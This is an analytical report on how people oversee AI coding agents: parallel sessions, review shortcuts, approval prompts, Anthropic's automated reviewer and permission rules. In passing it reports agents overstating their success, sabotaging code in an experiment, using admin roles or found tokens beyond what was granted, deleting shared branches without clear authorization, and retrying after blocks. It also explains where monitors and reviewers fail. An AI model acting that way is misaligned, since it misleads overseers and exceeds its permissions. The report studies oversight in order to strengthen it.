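But OpenAI's runtime figures include pauses of up to 30 minutes, for example while a tool finishes, so an hour of agent time can contain less than an hour of output. People don't need to watch an agent while it waits for tests to run.

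A person who only checks results needs less time, and whether they can keep up depends on how long jobs take to run compared with how long they take to check. Someone with 71 agent-hours a day can check everything in eight hours only if the jobs take about nine times as long to run as to check. A five-hour job whose report takes half an hour to check meets that condition, but a one-hour job that takes ten minutes to check doesn't. Longer tasks can therefore be easier to keep up with if the results are easy to check.

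### Running several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly run coding agents in parallel. All worked in Microsoft's research organization, and half were PhD interns. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement. They typically started a second or third session to fill the time they spent waiting for the first.

All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Another kept to a single screen to keep track. Participants most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response. They would return to a session and find that the agent had been waiting for an answer.

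When someone misses an agent's question, time is wasted, but the agent does no damage while it is stopped waiting for an answer. It is more worrying if the agent guesses the answer and continues, because then nothing alerts the person that there was a question.

The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks both with and without it. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 out of six tasks instead of 4.2, and at their busiest ran about one more agent at once. They rated their own ability to notice when an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 on a seven-point scale with the tool, compared with 3.6 without it.

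Participants' sense of control rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.3, and their rating of how well they could redirect the agents rose from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant, although a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people. A dashboard can show that an agent has finished without showing whether its code is right. One participant preferred to work without the tool and, when using it, "[ended up] not thinking as hard."

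The study also can't show whether the extra speed let more mistakes through. The researchers confirmed that each task reported as complete had a matching change in the code, which is less thorough than a full review.

### How developers supervise without watching

Dhanorkar and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people do when they don't watch their agents. In their 2025 interviews with 17 developers, they identified four forms of oversight.

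The first is control beforehand, which includes settings, limits and standing instructions. One developer described a file of basic instructions for the agent as "the most important asset". Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One, who used an agent that another team had set up, couldn't choose which model it ran on.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before any work starts. Developers split big jobs into small pieces they could test separately, and some wrote the central piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one.

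The developers rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never deliberately read its reasoning during a run, and those who looked usually just skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

They talked most about reviewing the code after the agent had finished, which they found difficult because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while working out where to make a small change, such as to a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might also have changed something else.

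Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to monitor their agents live because they gave them small jobs. If so, the finding may not apply to the day-long tasks that a quarter of individual Codex users were requesting by May 2026. Splitting a job into pieces that are easy to check is itself part of supervision, and users skip that part when they hand over the whole job in one request.

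To save time in review, the developers used four shortcuts.

They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said they looked only at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between.

The developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured what the product was supposed to do.

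They skimmed the work by looking over lists of functions or the agent's summary of its changes, and one had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code.

The developers trusted the agent when they were working in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted to not knowing Go well enough to judge. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers were similar.

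Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to check everything. They didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, but we can infer which errors each is likely to miss. Reading the plan won't show whether the agent followed it. Skimming may reveal a missing file, but probably not a reversed condition in the code. Two agents can agree because both misread the same unclear prompt.

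A more general weakness is that much of this evidence comes from the agent. The agent often helps write the plan, the tests and the summary, so a misunderstanding of the task can appear in all three. The summary can also be misleading. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their coding sessions that found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of them, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which sessions those are.

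### Who makes the decisions

Developers who plan carefully might still control what matters, even if they never see most of the agent's actions. Anthropic examined this in its June 2026 study of Claude Code, in which a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

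That division of labor fits what the interviewed developers said about joint planning. But these figures count every decision equally, and some execution decisions matter a great deal. An engineer may decide to delete old test accounts and leave Claude to choose the command. If the command also deletes real customers' accounts, the mistake is in execution, and someone who reviewed only the plan would have missed it.

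People who left more of the planning to Claude also checked in less often. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions.

The study also found that knowing the subject helps. Sessions in which the person appeared to be a novice at the task reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

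These comparisons are between sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, of similar value. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly could have made someone look like a novice.

"Verified success" is also a poor measure of supervision. It requires evidence such as passing tests, saved code or a user who says the result is what they wanted, so a developer who trusts the tests and saves faulty code would count as a success. The study suggests that people who know a subject are better at steering an agent, but it doesn't show that they catch more of its mistakes. Still, novices were the least able to recover when something went wrong, which is a reason to worry about developers who trust the agent most when the work is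 unfamiliar.

### How well people find mistakes afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find an agent's mistakes by reading its trace, the record of its steps and reasons. The three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent reported in its log that the cart contained three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held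 only two.

The second study compared different summaries of the trace. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable, which is much the same mistake as trusting a sensible plan.

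In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When participants caught a mistake, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%.

Judging by the averages in the paper, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, none with the new interface compared with two with the old one. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The study is too small to be sure of that difference, but a list of green check marks may make people more confident without making them better at finding mistakes.

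These participants knew they were looking for mistakes and could search the web themselves, so people at work may do worse. But the participants had about five minutes per answer and no stake in the result, so an employee who knows the subject and has an hour might do much better.

Agents' code can be just as hard to check. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which over 100 developers worked with agents that sabotaged the code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common cause, in 67% of the failures, was that the developer had barely reviewed the code. Sabotage is also harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, because the agent can give a plausible reason for it.

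### What people do with the work they receive

Developers reject a lot of agent work. In the SWE-chat data, users pushed back in nearly half of their prompts, and only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version the user saved. People deleted about 30%, and the agent rewrote most of the rest. The true survival rate is probably lower, because the data exclude sessions in which the user abandoned everything.

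In the April 2026 version of the data, 44.3% of agent code survived. The higher rate in the newer data may mean that agents improved or that people became less strict, and the mix of users and agents also changed. In the newer data, 65.0% of the agent's output survived when it wrote nearly all of the saved code, compared with 55.9% when the person wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues point out that this difference could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

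In open-source projects, contributors submit code changes as pull requests, which others can review before the project accepts them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed another 23%, and about 16% had a recorded review by a person. People may have read others without leaving a comment, so 16% is a minimum for the share that people checked.

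People seem to be reviewing agents' code more often. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with agent pull requests accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. Part of that drop could come from projects receiving more agent pull requests, which gives them more chances to review at least one. But most of the change was towards projects that reviewed every agent pull request, which a higher number of requests wouldn't explain. Projects still accepted agents' changes faster than people's, and a recorded review may not have been careful.

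Other results differ on whether people review agents' code more or less closely than human code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Both could be true if people skip many agent changes but spend longer on those they review. The extra rounds may also mean only that the code needed more fixing.

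### Whether planning and review can replace watching

Few people seem to watch their agents closely even when the jobs are small, and nobody can watch 71 agent-hours of work a day. Planning and review need to catch different mistakes, but they don't need to work as well as an attentive person following every step, because a firm with many agents wouldn't have that person anyway.

Suppose 100 jobs would go wrong, 40 because the agent misunderstood the task and 60 because it made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Suppose also that a manager who reads the plans carefully catches 30 of the 40 misunderstandings, leaving 70 bad jobs. Participants in the third trace study caught 54% of wrong answers. If the manager checks the finished work and catches the same share, about 32 bad jobs get through. If the manager treats the plan as proof of what the agent did and skips the review, all 70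 get through.

Review works better when the evidence doesn't come from the agent. A person can write the tests before the agent starts, or compare the total on an invoice with the purchase order. These checks can also be quick, which matters to someone who has seven minutes for each hour an agent works. A longer summary from the agent takes more time to read, and the reviewer still has to rely on the agent's account.

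Neither planning nor review will stop a mistake that appears only during the work and does its harm at once. If an agent emails the wrong price to 5,000 customers, a reviewer who discovers it the next morning can apologize but can't take back the emails. The firm has to prevent such an action by limiting the agent's permissions or adding a check just before it happens. Live monitoring would help only if the person watching noticed in time.

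When people can undo an agent's work, they can plan and review it instead of watching it, as long as somebody has time to do both properly. A firm can estimate how much work its employees can supervise this way. For example, an employee who has two hours a day for review and needs 15 minutes to check each finished job can supervise eight jobs a day, even if the agents could finish 40.

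## Whether approval prompts stop harmful actions

An approval prompt is often a firm's last chance to stop an agent before it does something irreversible. The prompt helps only if the person reads each request and refuses the harmful ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures on how people answer approval prompts, to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts in Claude Code with an automated reviewer.

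### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company sees this high rate as a sign that many people approve them without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably routine.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence of whether people read the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, catching every dangerous command lowers a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. People also reject harmless commands, for example when the agent is approaching the task the wrong way, so a user could reject 3% of prompts and still approve every dangerous one.

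Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a lower approval rate of 93%. If the two figures count the same thing, users went from rejecting 7% of prompts to rejecting 3% in under five months. This could be because users became less careful or because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. The figures may also count different things. If the March figure included plans as well as single actions, and users rejected each at the August rates, plans would need to make up only about a ninth of the total to lower approval to 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so the two figures aren't good evidence of a trend.

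In August, Anthropic compared the 3% of single actions that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject, and took the difference as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If each action had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would object to something in about 39% of 16-action plans, even if they paid no more attention to plans. People also tend to ask for a plan when they expect to have opinions about the approach, and rejecting one wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. So the 39% rejection rate shows that people use plans to steer the agent, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

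### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people refuse harmful commands by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

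The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people rejected only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
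| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A firm that used both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than with the reviewer alone. If each session had 30 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 31,000 prompts to stop six commands that the reviewer missed.

People mostly failed to catch the commands that the software reviewer missed. They rejected only 5% of the commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had failed independently, people would have stopped about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses. The commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to catch too.

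People's detection rate fell during a session from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be due to which testers were still answering prompts by then, since those who get through 50 may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells the reviewer as part of its product and had already decided to make it the default when it published these results. That's a good reason to look for flaws in the design, but sampling error could explain only a few points of the 75-percentage-point gap. The sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite also points the same way, as 94% of developers in it failed to detect that an agent had sabotaged their code.

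The testers had nothing to lose, because the systems weren't theirs. An engineer who knows which database holds the customer records may react to its name in a command when a hired tester wouldn't. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than an engineer during routine work.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could have two explanations. About one person in seven may read prompts carefully and catch nearly every dangerous command, or everyone may catch about one in seven. If the first explanation is right, a firm could give risky work to the careful people. The vendor would have had to plant several dangerous commands in each session to tell which explanation is right.

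The planted commands may also have been easy to catch. They were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's task, so a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should spot them easily. Real mistakes tend to look like reasonable next steps. Anthropic reported in its March post that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

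Those 52 actions can't show how well people would have done, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed. It does show that employees sometimes refuse a bad command, which is easy to overlook given the 13.6% figure.

A reviewer that blocked everything would also have caught every planted command, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. But in March it ran the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That test used different data and an older version of the reviewer, but its result makes it unlikely that the reviewer scored well simply by blocking many commands.

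This evidence does not show that a careful person does worse than the software. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the software is "arguably a regression". Based on the figures for the 52 real actions, a person would need to catch more than 83% of bad actions to do better than the software. An expert who sees five important requests a day could do that, but people in the studies so far have not come close. In the trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who knew they were looking for mistakes caught only about 54% of wrong answers.

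### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

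Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two kinds of approval were equally safe. For example, serious harm might occur in 63 of 100,000 sessions of each kind. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, including the 63 harmful ones, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 of the others, again including the 63 harmful ones, the share would be 2.4%. They might flag more of these because longer sessions contain more that looks suspicious. Anthropic could rule out this explanation by publishing how many sessions of each kind there were and how many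 it flagged.

People also chose which kind of approval to use. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who follows that advice will have more manual sessions where a mistake scores 7 or above, which could make manual approval look less safe than it is. The reviewer was also still a research preview in May and June, so the people who used it may have been unusually keen or skilled.

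Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful command, because many users had saved allow rules broad enough to let nearly any command through without a prompt. Anthropic's reviewer ignores such rules, so some of the difference between the two settings may come from commands that nobody was asked about. That part of the difference still matters to a firm choosing between the settings, but it isn't evidence about how well people read prompts.

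The production data have some value because they involve real users with something to lose, and their results are in the same direction as the experiment's. On their own, they would be too weak to show that the reviewer prevents harm.

Agents will also do more work once the prompts are gone. Anthropic says that customers on its business plans who use the reviewer ship about 25% more pull requests, though these customers chose the setting themselves. More work creates more opportunities for harm, but in the experiment, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the reviewer did. If that ratio held at work, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before the firm was worse off.

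### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic calls the setting auto mode. In the design it described in March, the agent can read and search files without a check, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can see the edits in the version history and reverse them. A separate Claude model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and allows or blocks each action before it runs.

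The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons it through. In the March tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, the reviewer missed 17% of the overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

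If a firm's agents take 10,000 checked actions, 20 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about 19 of the dangerous actions and about 850 harmless ones. With the second stage, the reviewer would stop about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage is sensible, because few people would put up with 850 false alarms. But Anthropic made that choice for its customers, and a bank might have preferred a different balance from a games studio.

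The reviewing model receonly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results that tools return, and it removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to approve an action. As a result, the model sometimes lacks facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

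Much of the reviewer's decision depends on what the user authorized. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so it should block that deletion.

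In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. A person answering an approval prompt has the advantage of knowing what they meant, but this only helps if they read the prompt.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the program stops.

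An agent that keeps trying can therefore make three attempts before a person has to decide. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, since a model that has blocked one version of a command will usually block a close variant. But the 89% from the experiment covers only single attempts.

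Anthropic says the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May at its customer Gusto, a payroll company. Gusto's engineers had been getting so tired of prompts that some moved towards bypassing checks entirely. At Anthropic itself, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Nobody has reported how many of Gusto's blocks prevented harm and how many were false alarms.

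### How the reviewer became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for one of its business plans (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It opened the setting to all Claude Code users on July 10 and made it the default for most paying customers five weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Where new sessions start with the automated reviewer |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
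| September 28 | Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic gave large companies more time. In August, it kept the reviewer optional for Enterprise customers and for firms that use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, so that administrators could look at the change first. It planned to switch them within about a month. The September 28 change, listed in Anthropic's record of releases, also applies to these customers unless someone has set a different default. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before making the switch, but gave no date.

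That was still the case in late November. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes the reviewer as the default mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can set a different default for the whole company or turn the reviewer off.

The default is also spreading to sessions without a person at the keyboard. On September 29, Anthropic extended it to scripted sessions on outside providers. On November 4, it changed the assistant that helps firms set up agents on its platform, so that a new agent's use of built-in tools goes through automated review unless the firm chooses otherwise. These agents might handle invoices or customer messages, but no published test of the reviewer covers that kind of work.

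OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar permission mode called "Auto-review". Anthropic used it as a comparison in its August post, shortly after OpenAI released a new version of it. Anthropic is therefore not the only vendor with this arrangement, but this doesn't show that Codex sessions start in Auto-review or that many people use it. According to IMDA's framework, Tencent's CodeBuddy still asks a person before it runs a command, unless the person has saved a rule. So far, the evidence supports a change of default at one large vendor rather than across the industry.

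Some users objected less to the reviewer than to its being turned on by default. Vonk had knowingly chosen the setting in June, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) warned that the update may have loosened a team's safety "without anyone signing off on it."

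Judging by the experiment, Ganglani is probably wrong about safety in a typical team, where the prompts were stopping very little. But a team that did read its prompts may have lost a working control in a routine software update. Ganglani is right about the missing sign-off. It matters whether safety improved or worsened, because a firm can't adjust its other controls to a change it doesn't know about.

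The vendor decides what an agent does when nobody answers a prompt, as two changes to Claude Code show. A July 1 release gave users 60 seconds to respond when the agent asked for their input, after which the agent could carry on without them (Alders, 2026). Since September 23, however, when Claude Code asks about a dangerous deletion in auto mode and nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command and the agent has to find another way.

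### Whether this is still human control

*Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) distinguishes the settings by who approves each action: the user, a classifier, a list of saved rules, or nobody. By that test, people who use auto mode have given up control over individual actions, but whether they have given up all control depends on what else they decide.

A firm can tell the reviewer which code repositories, storage and internal services count as its own, add categories of action to block, and allow exceptions. It can also set "hard denies", which the reviewer never approves, even if an employee asks for the action. If the firm has marked a tool as needing approval, no mode of Claude Code approves its use automatically. Depending on the settings, Claude Code either asks a person or refuses the action. Anyone watching can also interrupt the agent.

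Managers control most work by setting rules in advance rather than approving each action. A finance director sets a payment limit, says who may sign above it, and expects the bank to enforce it. One rule against sending customer data outside the company covers thousands of actions that no employee would have time to review. If the realistic alternative is a person who stops one dangerous command in seven, requiring that person's approval seems to do more to make the company look in control than to protect customer data.

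A good argument against relying on rules is that they have to be interpreted, and in auto mode a model does the interpreting. For example, it may be unclear whether "Don't touch shared systems" covers a test server that two teams use. A bank can enforce a payment limit by comparing two numbers, but the reviewing model has to judge what an employee meant, and it makes most of its mistakes there.

Anthropic also wrote most of the rules, including the fixed part of the reviewer's instructions and the more than 20 default rules about what to block. Customers can start without writing any of their own. The agent and its reviewer are both Claude models, so they may misunderstand a request in the same way. A firm that has never opened the settings has left Anthropic to decide what to block, and the employees who used to answer the prompts may not know the rules.

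Approval prompts also led users to refuse commands that were pointless or went about the task in the wrong way. The reviewer checks for danger and authorization, so it will let a safe but pointless command through. Users can still interrupt the agent or reject the finished work, but nothing now makes them look at what it is doing. Over months, they may know less about how their own systems change.

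Automated review also makes accountability harder. When an employee approves a command that deletes customer records, the firm at least knows who approved it. But it would be unfair to blame someone for one bad click in the two-hundredth prompt of the week, so approval prompts often gave employees a responsibility they couldn't really exercise. When an automated reviewer allows the command, no employee made that decision, so nobody is responsible unless the firm puts someone in charge of the reviewer's rules.

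On balance, setting rules and being able to intervene can count as human control if someone at the firm chose the rules and checks how the automated reviewer applies them. Otherwise, the automated reviewer may still make the agent safer, but Anthropic has most of the control. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Given how its testers performed, that advice will help only if there are few reviews, the person reviewing knows the system, and the firm allows time for them.

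A firm can check the vendor's figures by repeating the experiment on a copy of its own systems, with 100 commands that its engineers know would be harmful there, such as a query that exports the customer table to a personal account. It would test the automated reviewer on all of them and slip a few into the prompts its staff answer. If the reviewer misses the customer export, the firm can block that action outright before an agent tries it on the live system.

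## Whether agents' permissions stay narrow

Narrow permissions are an obvious way to deal with tired reviewers and fallible classifiers, because neither has to judge each action. But someone has to set the limits, and people can widen any that get in the way.

### How the limits fit together

One limit on what an agent can do is the account it uses. When an agent connects to a billing database, the database checks its credentials, such as a password or access token, and gives it that account's rights. A firm can create an account for the agent that can only read invoices. If the firm instead lets the agent use an engineer's account, the agent can do anything the engineer can, including things the engineer has never done.

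In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits, so a command that tries to open a file outside the permitted folders fails.

The agent software then applies its own rules. Besides allow rules, Claude Code has deny rules, which block a type of action, and ask rules, which trigger an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is narrower.

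Individual users can write these rules, teams can store them with a project's code, and administrators can impose them on every machine in the firm. For most settings, the administrator's choice comes first, followed by options typed at the start of a session, a user's settings for one project, the team's settings for that project, and the user's general settings. Anthropic treats permission rules differently by combining the rules from every level, so a denial in one settings file holds whatever the others allow. Here is how that might work at an invented firm:

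| What the agent wants to do | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | The user allows it | It runs |
| Publish code to the shared repository | The team's rule is to ask, the user allows it | A person has to answer |
| List files in cloud storage | The firm denies all cloud commands, the user allows this one | Blocked |
| Install a package | None | Depends on the permission mode |

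Other products may not apply the rules in this order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions behind agent software, lists checking refusals first as a requirement, but Joshi's own product did not meet it.

Administrators can also turn off the mode that bypasses permission checks, and make Claude Code ignore every permission rule that users and teams have written. But Anthropic warns of gaps in coverage, so security teams still need to check that their policies are in force. A policy file installed on employees' laptops doesn't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. Those sessions need a policy from Anthropic's console. If a firm sends two policies to the same machine, Claude Code by default applies the higher-ranked one and ignores most of the other.

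A rule that denies a command also blocks less than it appears to, because it checks the command's text and not everything the program does. Anthropic recommends using a sandbox when a limit must be enforced. By default, most sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

Many developers also write rules in a text file that the agent reads before it starts work, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. A line such as "never put customer secrets in logs" influences what the model tries to do but, unlike a deny rule, doesn't block the action.

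*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules matched one of Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% did, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A ban on a particular command has an exact equivalent in a deny rule, but a ban on saving passwords in the code has none, because the built-in controls can check which command the agent runs but not whether the saved content contains a password.

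A team could add a scanner for that, so some of the unmatched rules are enforceable. But Yan counted controls whether or not the developer had turned them on, so the share of rules that built-in controls were enforcing may be even lower. The files came from the top of GitHub's search results, and firms' private files may differ. An AI model did most of the classification, though two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages.

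Yan also points out that developers who write an unenforceable rule get no feedback comparable to the failed test they would see if their code were faulty, so they may not realize that the rule needs a separate control.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) compared a rules file with an enforced limit. Three coding agents did small jobs in which they could take a forbidden action, such as using a destructive administrator function that the job didn't need. Some runs had a rules file of about 300 words and others had none. In all runs, a filter outside the agent blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Dhuri had turned off the agents' own approval prompts.

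An agent attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked all five. The agent in each case was OpenCode, running on a DeepSeek model. With only 15 runs for each combination of file and boundary, the difference between three attempts and two is too small to show whether the file helped. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the rules file never ran without the filter in these tests, so the study can't show what the file would have done alone. In 7 of 45 runs with a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service, which refused them in three.

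The filter's perfect record isn't surprising, since Dhuri had listed the forbidden requests in advance. No such list could cover every request ruled out by an instruction like "be careful with customer data".

In one set of five tasks in the study, when there was no rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project every time. When a rules file told it not to use credentials it hadn't been given, no such token reached the service, although the filter blocked one attempt. This suggests the file had some influence, but five runs are too few to be sure.

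In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, OpenAI's Codex applied the file's line about guarding against repeated requests more widely than the other three agents did. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores hardly changed. Dhuri worked alone, wrote the rules, tasks and tests, and acknowledges that Codex's reading was defensible. Even so, the agents interpreted the same instruction differently. An instruction is still worth writing when no control can express the rule, but a firm shouldn't treat it as a limit on what an agent can do.

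### How users widen their settings

Anthropic provides the best figures on how people set permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs through an interpreter such as Python. If these are all shares of active users, as they appear to be, about 1.5% of users had written only narrower rules.

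The command "python" runs whatever program the user or agent gives it in the Python programming language. A developer who is tired of approving a script that adds up the day's invoices might write a rule that allows any Python command. The agent can then run the script without asking, but it can also write a program that deletes the invoices and run that without asking. Because the rule doesn't limit what the program does, the only limits left may be the sandbox, if there is one, and the rights of the developer's account.

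The developer could have chosen a much narrower rule. Joshi distinguishes permission to run one exact command, any command that starts the same way, or a whole tool. When a Claude Code user clicks "don't ask again" on a prompt for running tests, the software saves a rule for that test command only. Anthropic says users manually created the rules counted in its 49.5% figure, so the broad ones were probably deliberate.

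The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That rate can't last, because every user would have a shell rule within a year. The way the settings work would also lead us to expect some growth. A saved rule stays in force until someone removes it. Users have a reason to add a rule whenever a prompt annoys them, but no reason to delete an old rule that is too broad, because it causes them no inconvenience.

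Users started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. Sixty-two percent of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that figure is less useful because it groups people who turned off prompts for one test command with people who always work without checks.

Anthropic tells users to bypass checks only in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage. A developer who follows this advice has replaced the permission prompts with a stronger limit, but the 25% figure doesn't show how many developers did so.

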